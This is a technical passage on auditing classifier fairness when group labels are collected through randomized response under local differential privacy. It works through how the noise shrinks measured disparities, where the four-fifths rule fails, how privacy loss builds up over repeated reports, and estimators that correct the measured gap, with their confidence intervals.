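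The proof uses the two limits on F and M. Symmetric randomized response meets both with equality (for ε = ln 3, 0.25 + 3 × 0.25 = 1), so an observer of its reports can achieve every combination of error rates that the definition permits. No other ε-private method allows combinations beyond these. By a theorem that Blackwell published in 1953, if one method allows every combination of error rates that another does, someone can produce the second method's output by processing the first's.

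Symmetric randomized response is therefore optimal by every measure of usefulness that further processing cannot increase. The usual measures of information have this property, which is called the data processing inequality. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) extends the result to exchanges of several messages, proving that any differentially private protocol among people who each hold one bit can be simulated from their randomized responses. Applicants therefore could not give the auditor better data at the same ε by communicating with one another first.

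Holohan and colleagues reached the same design more directly. They considered only yes-or-no reports and looked for the 2×2 table that minimizes the variance of the estimated group share. The variance falls as either group's probability of a correct report rises, so in the best design at least one of the two ratios equals its limit, e^ε. With one ratio held at e^ε, the variance is smallest when the other also equals e^ε, which is true only of the symmetric table.

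A common alternative to randomized response is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution (a bell-like curve with a sharp peak) to the 0 or 1. With ε = ln 3, averaging 10,000 such reports gives a standard error of 0.0132 for the minority share, compared with 0.0092 for randomized response. Laplace noise can also leak the original value because of how computers store decimal numbers, as Waudby-Smith, Wu and Ramdas (2023) point out in *Nonparametric extensions of randomized response for private confidence sets*. Randomized response avoids this problem because its reports are always 0 or 1.

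Even the best design loses a lot of information. Suppose an auditor wants to distinguish a pool with a 10% minority from one with 12%. With true labels, the expected shares of 1s differ by two percentage points. Kairouz and colleagues showed that no ε-private method can preserve more than a fraction (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) of such a difference, which is the same as the earlier 2p − 1. At ε = ln 3 this fraction is one half, so the difference falls to one point.

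Duchi and colleagues studied the loss of precision for a much wider range of statistics. They defined the private minimax rate as the smallest worst-case error achievable with any estimator and any ε-private method. When ε is below 1, n private reports are as informative as at most about ε²n ordinary observations, up to a constant factor. Halving ε therefore requires about four times as many reports for the same precision. In the running example, 10,000 reports have the precision of about 890 direct answers at ε = 1, 225 at ε = 0.5 and 56 at ε = 0.25. Duchi and colleagues also found that Warner's 1965 procedure achieves the best possible rate for estimating group shares.

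The exact optimality result holds only for two groups. For more groups, Kairouz and colleagues found that a version of randomized response with one output per group is optimal when ε is large, while a method that first merges the groups into two sets is optimal when ε is small. In 100 random test cases with six categories, randomized response sometimes preserved only a tenth as much information as the best method at small ε. An auditor who asks about six ethnic groups therefore can't assume that the natural extension of Warner's design is optimal.

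Some systems use a weaker definition that adds a second parameter, δ, to the right-hand side of the inequality. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) describes the corresponding version of randomized response. With probability δ, the device releases the true label and marks it as true. Otherwise, it randomizes as usual. At δ = 0.01, about 100 of the 10,000 applicants would lose all protection. The single-coin survey satisfies this definition only if δ is at least 0.5, which is the share of majority members whose "no" identifies them.

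### Repeated reports

The guarantee weakens if the same person answers again with fresh noise. Each report can multiply the odds by up to e^ε, so m reports can multiply them by up to e^(mε), which makes the total privacy parameter mε. In the running example, two reports of 1 raise the probability of membership from 10% to 50%, and a third raises it to 75%. A report of 0 cancels a report of 1, but correct reports are more likely than incorrect ones and eventually outnumber them. The majority of eleven fresh reports is wrong about a person's group 3.4% of the time, compared with 25% for a single report.

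A hundred reports can leave almost no doubt about whether a person is a member of the group. Erlingsson and colleagues consider someone who has answered "yes" 75 times out of 100. The surplus of 50 "yes" answers multiplies the odds of membership by 3⁵⁰. If membership and non-membership were equally likely at first, the chance that the person is not a member is now about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁴.

The total reaches mε only in the worst case, when all m reports agree. *Heavy Hitters and the Structure of Local Privacy* (2017) shows that, except with a small probability β, m randomized responses together behave like a method whose parameter grows roughly as ε√(m ln(1/β)). This smaller bound helps most when each report is very noisy. With 100 reports at ε = 0.1, the worst case multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, about 22,000, but in all but a few percent of cases the factor is below about 12. With ε = ln 3, a typical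 set of 100 reports still identifies the person.

The ε values also add across different questions if their answers are related. Suppose applicants report both religion and ethnicity at ε = ln 3, and nearly everyone of one religion belongs to one ethnic group. Reporting both is then almost like reporting ethnicity twice, with a combined ε of up to 2 ln 3, or about 2.2.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues note that Apple used ε values of 2, 4 and 8 for different kinds of device data, and that other researchers have criticized it for not limiting the total ε over time. *Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy* (2023) tested an attack on one of Apple's methods that uses many reports from the same person. For the most vulnerable users, the attack could infer their most-used emoji skin tone and the political leaning of the news sites they were likely to visit. Emoji skin tone is similar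 to the attributes that a fairness audit collects.

The remedy is to randomize once and keep the result. In RAPPOR, which Google built to collect statistics from Chrome users who had opted in, the user's device randomizes the true value, stores the noisy answer and uses it in place of the truth from then on. If the stored answer equals the true label with probability 0.75, an observer who eventually learns the stored answer with certainty has still received only one report at ε = ln 3.

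RAPPOR also adds fresh noise to the stored answer each time it sends a report. This makes each report more private. It also makes it harder to track someone by their stored answer, which can serve as an identifier when it is a long string of bits. In one of the settings that Erlingsson and colleagues use, the device sends a 1 with probability 0.75 if the stored answer is 1, and with probability 0.5 if it is 0. For a single yes-or-no attribute, one report then has an ε of ln 1.4, about 0.34, and the total ε is at most ln 3 over any number of reports.

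Storing the answer also prevents the auditor from averaging away the noise. If the same 10,000 applicants report their stored labels every month, the same people have wrong labels each time, so randomization's contribution to the standard error of the minority share remains 0.0087. Twelve surveys with fresh noise would reduce it to 0.0025 but would reveal far more about each person.

The method works best for attributes that never change. Erlingsson and colleagues give the extreme example of asking people every day for their age in days. Each day's true answer predicts the next, so the reports gradually reveal the truth. Ethnicity is usually stable, but people can become disabled or change religion. If a device repeats its stored randomized answer and draws a new one only when the person's status changes, any change in the report proves that the status changed. At ε = ln 3, a switch from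 0 to 1 is also nine times as likely if the person joined the group as if they left it.

### What an observer can learn without the report

ε does not limit what an observer can learn from other information about a person. Suppose again that 75% of the minority and 25% of everyone else live in the north of the city. An address in the north triples the odds that an applicant belongs to the minority, exactly as a reported 1 does at ε = ln 3. Before any report, the address raises the probability from 10% to 25%. If the applicant then reports 1, the probability rises to 50%, and the guarantee applies only to this second increase.

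A smaller ε would limit that second increase further but leave the first unchanged, because randomizing the group label does not stop someone from guessing it from the rest of the application. If an observer can already infer membership with 90% probability from surname and address, that probability stays at 90% even after a report with ε = 0.

A person's choice of privacy setting can also reveal information about them. Waudby-Smith and colleagues allow each person to have a different ε, but the choice may depend only on earlier randomized reports, not on the true value. If minority applicants were more likely to choose the most private setting, that choice would reveal something about their group, and the report's ε would not account for it.

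The audit's results can also change what an observer believes about individuals. Suppose the auditor publishes the minority's share of 10% and the acceptance rates of 30% for the minority and 50% for the majority. Of the 5,200 rejected applicants, 700 belong to the minority, so anyone who learns that a particular applicant was rejected can raise the probability of minority membership from 10% to 13.5%. For an accepted applicant, the probability falls to 6.3%. These inferences apply equally to an applicant who refused to answer the group question, because they come from a pattern across the whole pool.

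Abowd and Schmutte describe differential privacy as a limit on how much an observer's conclusions depend on whether a person's data were used. One applicant's report has almost no effect on an estimate from 10,000 people, so withholding it would not prevent an observer from using the estimate to draw conclusions about that applicant. Such inferences can have larger consequences in small categories. If an audit finds that 60% of applicants for one job belong to the minority, an observer can assign that probability to every applicant for the job, including those who never sent a report.

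## How the noise changes a measured disparity

An auditor who sorts the applicants in the running example by their reports gets two sets that both consist mostly of majority applicants, so their acceptance rates are closer together than the true groups' rates. The expected counts show by how much, for a classifier that has already made its decisions without seeing anyone's report:

| | Minority applicants (accepted) | Other applicants (accepted) | All accepted | Acceptance rate |
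|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report 1 | 750 (225) | 2,250 (1,125) | 1,350 of 3,000 | 45.0% |
| Report 0 | 250 (75) | 6,750 (3,375) | 3,450 of 7,000 | 49.3% |

The naive estimate of the gap is 0.450 − 0.493 = −0.043, which is almost four-fifths smaller in magnitude than the true gap of −0.20.

### The shrinkage factor

The ratio of the measured gap to the true gap is the shrinkage factor, κ (kappa). To derive it, let r₁ be the minority's true acceptance rate and r₀ everyone else's. The device takes no account of anything except the true label, so minority applicants who report 1 have the same expected acceptance rate as minority applicants who report 0, and likewise for the majority. The acceptance rate for each report is therefore a weighted average of r₁ and r₀:

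P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = z) = r₁ P(A = 1 | Z = z) + r₀ P(A = 0 | Z = z) = r₀ + (r₁ − r₀) P(A = 1 | Z = z)

Subtracting the rate for Z = 0 from the rate for Z = 1 cancels the first r₀ and leaves

measured gap = (r₁ − r₀) × [P(A = 1 | Z = 1) − P(A = 1 | Z = 0)]

The expression in square brackets is κ. In the example, it is 0.250 − 0.036 = 0.214, and 0.214 × (−0.20) = −0.043.

Bayes' rule turns this into a formula that an auditor can use before collecting any data. The probability of membership is pπ/λ after a reported 1 and (1 − p)π/(1 − λ) after a reported 0. The difference between the two probabilities is π(p − λ)/(λ(1 − λ)), and p − λ equals (2p − 1)(1 − π), so

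κ = (2p − 1)π(1 − π) / (λ(1 − λ))

κ is therefore both the fraction of the true gap that survives in the reported labels and the difference that a person's report makes to the beliefs of an observer who knows only the group share. Making reports less revealing to that observer shrinks the measured gap by the same proportion. At p = 0.5, reports reveal nothing and κ is zero, so even a very biased classifier appears totally fair, as Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019) point out in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*.

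Other researchers have derived the same factor. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, write it as 1 − α − β, where α is the share of reported minority members who really belong to the majority and β is the share of reported majority members who really belong to the minority. With α = 0.75 and β = 0.036, this is again 0.214. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, derive the factor for devices that treat the two groups differently, replacing 2p − 1 with t₁ − t₀. For the birth-month question, the factor is 0.31. They apply it to gaps in outcomes instead of predictions, but the arithmetic is the same.

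The formula also gives the right limit for a test based on reported labels. To tolerate a true gap of at most 0.05 in this pool, an organization would have to flag any measured gap above 0.011. If it applied the 0.05 limit to the measured gap instead, it would tolerate a true gap of up to 0.23.

### How much of the gap survives

The next table shows the effect of ε when the minority makes up 10% of the pool. The last column gives κ for two groups of equal size.

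| ε | κ | Measured gap (true gap −0.20) | Measured ratio (true ratio 0.60) | κ for equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 | −0.018 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.19 | −0.039 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| ln 3 | 0.21 | −0.043 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.44 | −0.087 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 4.5 | 0.91 | −0.182 | 0.64 | 0.98 |

Group size affects the measured disparity as much as ε does. With equal groups, κ is 2p − 1, its maximum for a given randomizer, and a true gap of −0.20 appears as −0.10 at ε = ln 3. With a minority of 1%, κ at the same ε is only 0.026, so the same gap appears as −0.005. Two companies with equally biased classifiers and the same randomizer can therefore report very different disparities if one has a more balanced pool.

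The majority's wrong labels cause most of this shrinkage. If the device flipped only minority answers, a quarter of the minority would report 0, but they would be a small part of the reported majority, and the measured gap would be −0.195. If it flipped only majority answers, the measured gap would be −0.06, because 2,250 majority members would join the 1,000 minority members who report 1. Epidemiologists have found the same pattern in studies that misrecord some people's vaccination status. *Bias due to differential and non-differential disease- and exposure misclassification* shows that errors about unvaccinated people matter most when few people are vaccinated, and errors about vaccinated people matter most when many are.

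Statisticians have long known about this shrinkage. The measured gap is the slope from a regression of the decision on the reported label, and *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) credits Aigner with showing in 1973 that misclassifying a yes-or-no variable shrinks its coefficient. Epidemiologists call errors that are unrelated to the outcome "non-differential". According to the *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, from the European Union's food safety agency (EFSA), such errors in recording exposure usually bias an estimated effect toward zero, with some exceptions. For a binary group label randomized by a device with p above 0.5, the measured gap is, on average, always smaller than the true one and has the same sign.

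A larger sample does not reduce the bias. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) separates the error in an estimated gap into sampling noise, which shrinks as the sample grows, and bias from the wrong labels, which does not. If the 10,000 applicants are a random sample, the naive gap of −0.043 has a standard error of about 0.011 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.064 to −0.022. With a million applicants, the interval would narrow to between −0.045 and −0.041, but the estimate would still be wrong by 16 percentage points.

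In small samples, random error can be larger than the bias. *Exposure misclassification bias in the estimation of vaccine effectiveness* warns that a single naive estimate can be too high or too low, even though the bias always has the same direction. In an audit of 100 applicants from the same population, the naive gap would have a standard error of about 0.11. It would exceed the true gap of −0.20 in size about 7% of the time and would wrongly show the minority ahead about a third of the time.

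The bias grows with the true gap, so it is largest in the cases that an audit most needs to catch. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) prove in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* that the error in a measured gap is at most the size of the true gap multiplied by α + β, the sum of the two shares of wrong labels. This assumes that, within each true group, the errors are unrelated to the classifier's decisions. In the running example, the limit is 0.20 × 0.786 = 0.157, exactly what the naive estimate misses. For a true gap of −0.02, it would miss only 0.016.

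Randomized response satisfies this assumption by design if the classifier does not use the reports, but guessed labels may violate it. Awasthi and colleagues describe the assumption as plausible when surname is used to guess race and income is used to predict creditworthiness. But if the guess and the decision both depend on address, people with wrong labels may be accepted at unusual rates. *Who Is the Regression About?* finds this problem in LinkedIn data labeled by a language model, where the people the model misses are better paid than those it identifies. The classical formula does not account for this additional bias.

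### The acceptance ratio and the four-fifths rule

The noise also pulls the ratio of acceptance rates toward 1. The true ratio of 0.60 becomes 0.450/0.493 = 0.91 on reported labels, so a classifier that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it. It would continue to pass until ε reached about 2.2, at which point the device leaves 90% of labels unchanged.

At ε = ln 3 and with a minority of 10%, the measured ratio is below 0.80 only if the true ratio is below 0.097. A classifier could therefore accept 5% of the minority and 50% of everyone else and still appear to satisfy the rule. If it accepted no minority applicants, the measured ratio would be 0.78, just below the threshold. At ε = 0.5, total exclusion would give a measured ratio of 0.90, so the measured ratio could fall below the threshold only by chance.

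A ratio has no single shrinkage factor, because the noise changes the numerator and the denominator by different amounts. Dividing the measured ratio by κ therefore does not correct it. An auditor has to estimate the two true rates and then divide one by the other. The same applies to the ratios that New York City's law requires.

National Law Review reports that the EEOC's proposed withdrawal of the interpretive parts of its guidelines would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply them. The EEOC's regulatory agenda projected that the withdrawal would take effect in January 2027.

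### Different metrics shrink by different amounts

Each fairness metric compares the groups within a set of people, such as all applicants or only the qualified ones. The derivation of κ works for any such set, but π must be the minority's share of that set. The retention probability is 0.75 for every set. The table applies the formula to the metrics from the running example and to the gap in error rates. A group's error rate is the share of its members for whom the prediction differs from the outcome.

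| Metric | People compared | Minority share | κ | True gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical disparity | Everyone | 10.0% | 0.21 | −0.20 | −0.043 |
| Error rate | Everyone | 10.0% | 0.21 | +0.02 | +0.004 |
| Conditional disparity | With experience | 6.3% | 0.14 | −0.15 | −0.022 |
| Conditional disparity | Without experience | 16.7% | 0.31 | −0.10 | −0.031 |
| Equal opportunity | Qualified | 8.2% | 0.18 | −0.20 | −0.036 |
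| Equalized odds, second gap | Unqualified | 11.8% | 0.24 | −0.10 | −0.024 |
| Predictive parity | Accepted | 6.3% | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |

The true conditional disparity is larger among applicants with experience, but the measured one is larger among those without it, because the minority's share is higher there and the noise removes less of the disparity. An auditor who ranked the two sets of applicants by measured disparity would investigate the wrong one first. Differences in the minority's share also explain why statistical disparity and equal opportunity have different measured gaps, although both have a true gap of −0.20.

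For equal opportunity, Lamy and colleagues use separate values of α and β, calculated among qualified applicants only. The device flips group labels at the same rate for qualified and unqualified applicants, but the resulting mixtures differ when the true group shares differ between the two.

Equalized odds is especially vulnerable because it combines two gaps, which the noise can shrink by different factors. Suppose that half of another pool of 10,000 applicants are qualified, and that the minority makes up 5% of the qualified and 15% of the unqualified. A classifier has true gaps, in absolute value, of 0.20 among the qualified and 0.10 among the unqualified. At ε = ln 3, the values of κ are 0.12 and 0.29, so the measured gaps are 0.024 and 0.029. The classifier's main fault is that it turns away qualified minority applicants, but on reported labels the gap among unqualified applicants looks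 slightly larger.

This can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose that, in the same pool, the first classifier has a gap of 0.20 among the qualified and none among the unqualified, while the second has no gap among the qualified and one of 0.10 among the unqualified. If the violation is defined as the larger gap, the first classifier's true violation is twice the second's. On reported labels, however, the first's violation is 0.024 and the second's is 0.029, so a company that chose the classifier with the smaller measured violation would choose the less fair one.

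Statistical disparity avoids this problem within a single pool because its κ is the same for every classifier. This κ depends only on the device and the minority's share of all applicants. The measured gaps are all too small, but they are in the right order apart from sampling error.

Guessed labels can reverse even this ranking. Zhu and colleagues predicted race from last names in COMPAS, a dataset used to study predictions of reoffending. With the guessed labels, random forests appeared to have smaller disparities than decision trees, but their true disparities were larger. Some disparities above 0.10 appeared to be only 0.02.

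### Predictive parity depends on whom the classifier accepts

Predictive parity is measured only among accepted applicants, so π is the minority's share of those applicants. This share depends on whom the classifier accepts, so two classifiers can have different shrinkage factors even when an auditor evaluates them on the same people with the same reports.

Suppose a strict classifier accepts 100 minority applicants, of whom 60 are qualified, and 4,900 others, of whom 3,920 are qualified. Another classifier accepts 500 minority applicants, of whom 350 are qualified, and 4,500 others, of whom 3,600 are qualified. The results at ε = ln 3 are:

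| | Strict classifier | Other classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Minority share of accepted applicants | 2% | 10% |
| Qualified share, accepted minority | 60% | 70% |
| Qualified share, other accepted applicants | 80% | 80% |
| True gap | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| κ | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Measured gap | −0.010 | −0.021 |

The strict classifier has twice the true gap but half the measured gap. Its measured gap is smaller because it accepts so few minority applicants that majority members make up 94% of the accepted people who report 1. A company could reduce its measured violation of predictive parity by accepting fewer minority applicants, without making its decisions about them any more accurate.

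### When a measured gap of zero means no true gap

The noise shrinks a gap but removes it completely only if p is 0.5. Mozannar and colleagues prove that a classifier that does not use the reported labels has exact parity on those labels if and only if it has exact parity on the true ones. Their Proposition 1 covers statistical disparity, equalized odds, error rates, predictive parity and the counterpart of predictive parity for rejected applicants.

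For two groups, the result follows from the formula for κ. Multiplying zero by κ gives zero, and if κ is positive, the measured gap can be zero only if the true gap is zero. The general proof writes the acceptance rate for each report as a weighted average of the true groups' rates. In the running example:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1) = 0.250 r₁ + 0.750 r₀

P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0) = 0.036 r₁ + 0.964 r₀

The weights in each line add up to 1, so if both true groups have the same rate c, both measured rates are also c. Conversely, if both measured rates are c, then r₁ = r₀ = c solves the two equations, and it is the only solution because the two lines have different weights. With more groups, the weights form a square matrix whose rows add up to 1. Mozannar and colleagues show that this matrix has an inverse, so the same argument applies.

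In the running example, predictive parity holds on the true labels, so it also holds on the reported ones. Similarly, the classifier that uses only an applicant's district has zero gap within each district, whichever labels the auditor uses.

The proposition requires exact parity, and it describes expected rates, not the rates in one sample. Approximate parity on reported labels is a much weaker finding, because the true gap is larger by a factor of 1/κ. If an audit of the 10,000 applicants measured a gap of zero, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±0.021, which is compatible with a true gap of up to ten percentage points in either direction. The auditor therefore could not conclude that the classifier is fair.

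With more than two groups, the proposition applies to parity among all of them, not to each pair. Suppose three groups make up 80%, 10% and 10% of a pool, with acceptance rates of 50%, 50% and 30%. A device reports the true group with probability 0.6 and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. The measured rates are 49.2%, 48.3% and 45.0%. The first two groups now appear to differ slightly because a larger proportion of the smaller one's labels are wrong. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh prove that the largest gap between any two groups cannot grow under this kind of device. Here it falls from 20 percentage points to about 4.

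### Classifiers that use the reported label

All these results assume that the classifier does not use Z. If it does, acceptance can depend on the report even among people with the same true label. The measured rates are then no longer averages of r₁ and r₀, so the measured gap places no limit on the true gap.

An example from Mozannar and colleagues shows how badly the audit can fail. Applied to the running example, it needs a classifier that can tell applicants' true groups from their other features and also sees their reports. The classifier rejects every minority applicant. Among majority applicants, it accepts two-thirds of those who report 1 and about 52% of those who report 0:

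| | Minority accepted | Others accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report 1 | 0 of 750 | 1,500 of 2,250 | 1,500 of 3,000 = 50% |
| Report 0 | 0 of 250 | 3,500 of 6,750 | 3,500 of 7,000 = 50% |
| Everyone | 0 of 1,000 | 5,000 of 9,000 | 5,000 of 10,000 = 50% |

The measured gap is zero even though the true gap is −0.56. The reported minority includes accepted majority applicants whose labels the device flipped, and they raise its acceptance rate to match the reported majority's.

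An organization could make a smaller version of this mistake while trying to be fair. Suppose it sees the naive gap of −0.043 in the original example and closes it by accepting 129 randomly chosen rejected applicants who reported 1. About 88 of them would belong to the majority, because most people who report 1 do. The minority's true acceptance rate would rise from 30% to 34%, and the majority's from 50% to 51%. The gap measured from the reported labels would be zero, but the true gap would still be −0.17.

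The noise can also make a classifier that treats the true groups equally appear to discriminate. Mozannar and colleagues describe such a classifier. With p = 0.75, it accepts two-thirds of the people whose reports match their true labels and nobody else, so it accepts half of each true group. On the reported labels, it accepts 500 of the 3,000 people who report 1 and 4,500 of the 7,000 who report 0. The measured gap is −0.48, although the true gap is zero.

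In their appendix, Mozannar and colleagues add that the result for predictive parity does not need the assumption that decisions are unrelated to the reports within each true group. This appears to be a mistake, because their derivation drops the report from a conditional probability, a step that requires a version of that assumption. A classifier that uses Z can break the result in the running example:

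| | Accepted minority (qualified) | Accepted others (qualified) | Qualified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report 1 | 150 (90) | 450 (390) | 480 of 600 = 80% |
| Report 0 | 50 (30) | 950 (770) | 800 of 1,000 = 80% |

The reported groups have exact predictive parity, but the true groups do not: 60% of accepted minority applicants are qualified, compared with 83% of accepted majority applicants. The reported groups don't show this difference because the majority applicants the classifier accepts are more often qualified if they reported 1 than if they reported 0.

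For equalized odds, Mozannar and colleagues note that a classifier's decisions only have to be independent of Z among people with the same true label and outcome. They see no clear way to achieve this except by withholding the report when the classifier makes its decision. An auditor should therefore check which inputs the classifier receives before interpreting the measured gap. A developer can still train the classifier on other people's reports, but should audit it on applicants whose reports were not in the training data. Otherwise, a model that has memorized individual records could reproduce the effect of seeing Z.

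## Recovering the true disparity

The noise shrinks a measured gap by a predictable factor, so an auditor who knows the retention probability p can undo the shrinkage. The correction uses only the reports, the classifier's decisions and p. It assumes that the classifier does not use the reports and that the device keeps labels with probability p.

### The correction

The auditor follows four steps:

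1. Replace each reported label Z with a corrected label, w = (Z − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1).
2. Add up w over all applicants to estimate the number of minority applicants, and over accepted applicants to estimate how many of them the classifier accepted. Divide the second total by the first to get the minority's acceptance rate.
3. Do the same with 1 − w in place of w to get everyone else's acceptance rate.
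4. Subtract.

At p = 0.75, w is 1.5 for someone who reports 1 and −0.5 for someone who reports 0. Neither value is a possible label for one person, but on average w equals the true label A. A minority applicant reports 1 three-quarters of the time, so the average of w is 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 1. Any other applicant reports 1 a quarter of the time, so the average is 0.25 × 1.5 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.

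The expected counts from the running example give the true gap exactly:

| | Applicants | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report 1 | 3,000 | 1,350 | 0.450 |
| Report 0 | 7,000 | 3,450 | 0.493 |
| Minority, corrected | 1.5 × 3,000 − 0.5 × 7,000 = 1,000 | 1.5 × 1,350 − 0.5 × 3,450 = 300 | 0.30 |
| Rest, corrected | 1.5 × 7,000 − 0.5 × 3,000 = 9,000 | 1.5 × 3,450 − 0.5 × 1,350 = 4,500 | 0.50 |

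The corrected estimate is 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20, compared with a naive estimate of −0.043.

The same calculation can be written as inverting the 2×2 table that describes the device. Multiplying the true counts by the table gives the expected reported counts, so multiplying the reported counts by the table's inverse estimates the true ones. *A Simple Algorithm for Estimating Distribution Parameters from n-Dimensional Randomized Binary Responses* points out that the inverse has the same form as the table, with p replaced by p/(2p − 1). Here the inverse has 1.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere, which are the two values of w.

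Mozannar and colleagues reach the same estimate in more steps. They solve the equations that express each reported group's acceptance rate as a weighted average of the true groups' rates. The weights depend on the unknown group shares, so they first estimate those shares by inverting the device's table.

With randomized labels alone, weighting people by their probability of belonging to the minority makes the error worse. In the running example, that probability is 0.25 after a reported 1 and 0.036 after a reported 0, and the weighted acceptance rates are 0.461 and 0.482. The resulting gap of −0.021 is half the naive one. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, use weights of this kind for LinkedIn members, with probabilities estimated mainly from surname and location. Mozannar and colleagues show that probability weights recover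 equalized odds in large samples if the probabilities take account of the outcome and every feature that the classifier uses, a condition that probabilities based only on the report do not meet.

### Equal opportunity and other metrics

For equal opportunity, the auditor applies the same steps to qualified applicants only (Y = 1). On average, 1,425 of the 4,900 qualified applicants report 1, and the classifier accepts 1,080 of them. It accepts 2,760 of the 3,475 who report 0. The corrected counts are

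- minority: (1.5 × 1,080 − 0.5 × 2,760) / (1.5 × 1,425 − 0.5 × 3,475) = 240/400 = 0.60
- rest: (1.5 × 2,760 − 0.5 × 1,080) / (1.5 × 3,475 − 0.5 × 1,425) = 3,600/4,500 = 0.80

so the gap is again −0.20. Repeating the calculation among unqualified applicants gives the other half of equalized odds, and restricting it to accepted applicants gives predictive parity. The values of w are the same in every subset. For the four-fifths rule, dividing the corrected rates for all applicants gives 0.30/0.50 = 0.60.

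### What the correction costs

The corrected estimate is right on average in large samples, but it varies much more from one audit to another than an estimate from true labels would. Each corrected label equals the true label plus an error whose average is zero and whose variance is

v = p(1 − p)/(2p − 1)² = e^ε/(e^ε − 1)²

This variance is the same for both groups and equals 3/4 at ε = ln 3. Dividing it by the number of applicants gives the amount that the device adds to the variance of an estimated group share.

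To find the variance of the gap, let r₁ and r₀ be the true acceptance rates. The error in the estimated minority rate is exactly Σw(Ŷ − r₁)/Σw, and in a large sample Σw is close to nπ. Treating the other group in the same way and subtracting shows that the error in the gap is approximately the average over applicants of

φ = w(Ŷ − r₁)/π − (1 − w)(Ŷ − r₀)/(1 − π)

Writing w as A plus its error splits φ into the part that true labels would give and a part due to the device. The two parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

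Var(gap) ≈ (1/n) × [ r₁(1 − r₁)/π + r₀(1 − r₀)/(1 − π) + v × E(Ŷ − m)² / (π(1 − π))² ]

where m = (1 − π)r₁ + πr₀. In the example, m is 0.32 and E(Ŷ − m)² is 0.275. The first two terms in the brackets add up to 2.4, and the device adds 25.5. Dividing the total by 10,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.053, compared with 0.015 for true labels. To match the precision of true labels, the auditor would need almost 12 times as many people, or about 117,000 applicants.

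For these 10,000 applicants alone, rather than a wider population, the standard error is 0.050, all of it due to the device.

The estimate of the equal opportunity difference is less precise because it uses only the 4,900 qualified applicants. Its standard error is 0.078, compared with 0.025 for true labels, so a 95% interval around −0.20 would run from −0.35 to −0.05.

In the next table, the acceptance rates stay at 0.30 and 0.50, while ε and the minority's share vary. The last three columns show the number of people the auditor needs with randomized labels divided by the number needed with true labels.

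| ε | v | Standard error (10,000 people, 10% minority) | Extra people, 50% minority | Extra people, 10% minority | Extra people, 1% minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.92 | 0.116 | 17× | 57× | 540× |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.058 | 4.8× | 14× | 128× |
| ln 3 | 0.75 | 0.053 | 4.1× | 12× | 105× |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.029 | 1.8× | 3.6× | 26× |
| 4.5 | 0.01 | 0.017 | 1.05× | 1.2× | 2.6× |

For small ε, v is close to 1/ε², so halving ε again requires about four times as many people. The auditor also needs more people when the minority is small. Even with true labels, the variance of the estimate would grow in proportion to 1/π, and the variance that the device adds grows in proportion to 1/π². With a minority of 1% and ε = ln 3, the auditor would need about 800,000 applicants to reach the standard error that 10,000 give for a minority of 10%.

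Juarez and Korolova (2022), in *You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure*, find a similar pattern for a model that runs on people's phones. They measure whether it performs equally well for two groups, and they randomize each person's performance score as well as the group label, because the score could reveal the group. To keep the error in the gap below 0.1 with 99% probability, the better of their methods at each size needs an ε of about 1.9 with 100,000 people, 0.6 with a million and 0.2 with ten million. Ten times as many people allow an ε about three times smaller. These figures are conservative because they come from an inequality that holds for any distribution of the errors. The error grows rapidly for minorities below 1%.

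An auditor can measure the gap about as well with 850 true labels as with 10,000 randomized ones. If 850 applicants were willing to give their true group, and their willingness was unrelated to whether the classifier accepted them, the auditor would not need a randomizing device. Mozannar and colleagues draw this comparison between privacy and missing labels, and prove that an estimate from volunteers is reliable if volunteering is unrelated to the classifier's decision within each group and outcome.

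### Confidence intervals

The quantity φ also gives a confidence interval. The auditor calculates it for each applicant with the estimated rates and group share in place of the true ones, takes its standard deviation and divides by √n. Statisticians call this approach the delta method, and φ the influence function. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) builds intervals for fairness metrics in this way from data with true group labels. With reported labels, φ takes only four values in the running example:

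| | Number | w | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, reports 1 | 1,350 | 1.5 | 10.78 |
| Rejected, reports 1 | 1,650 | 1.5 | −4.78 |
| Accepted, reports 0 | 3,450 | −0.5 | −4.33 |
| Rejected, reports 0 | 3,550 | −0.5 | 2.33 |

The average is zero and the standard deviation is 5.28, so the standard error is 5.28/100 = 0.053. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.30 to −0.10. With true labels, it would run from −0.23 to −0.17.

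The bootstrap gives an interval without a formula. The auditor draws 10,000 applicants at random from the file, with repeats allowed, calculates the corrected gap, and does this about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The auditor doesn't randomize the reported labels again, because they already contain the device's noise.

Osoba and colleagues typically use 1,000 bootstrap samples. In production, they compare the groups' separate intervals and treat a disparity as statistically significant if any two do not overlap. This rule is somewhat stricter than checking whether the interval for the gap contains zero. At the acceptance rates in the example, the groups' intervals separate once the measured gap exceeds 0.109, while the interval for the gap excludes zero from 0.103. With true labels, these thresholds are further apart, at 0.039 and 0.030 respectively.

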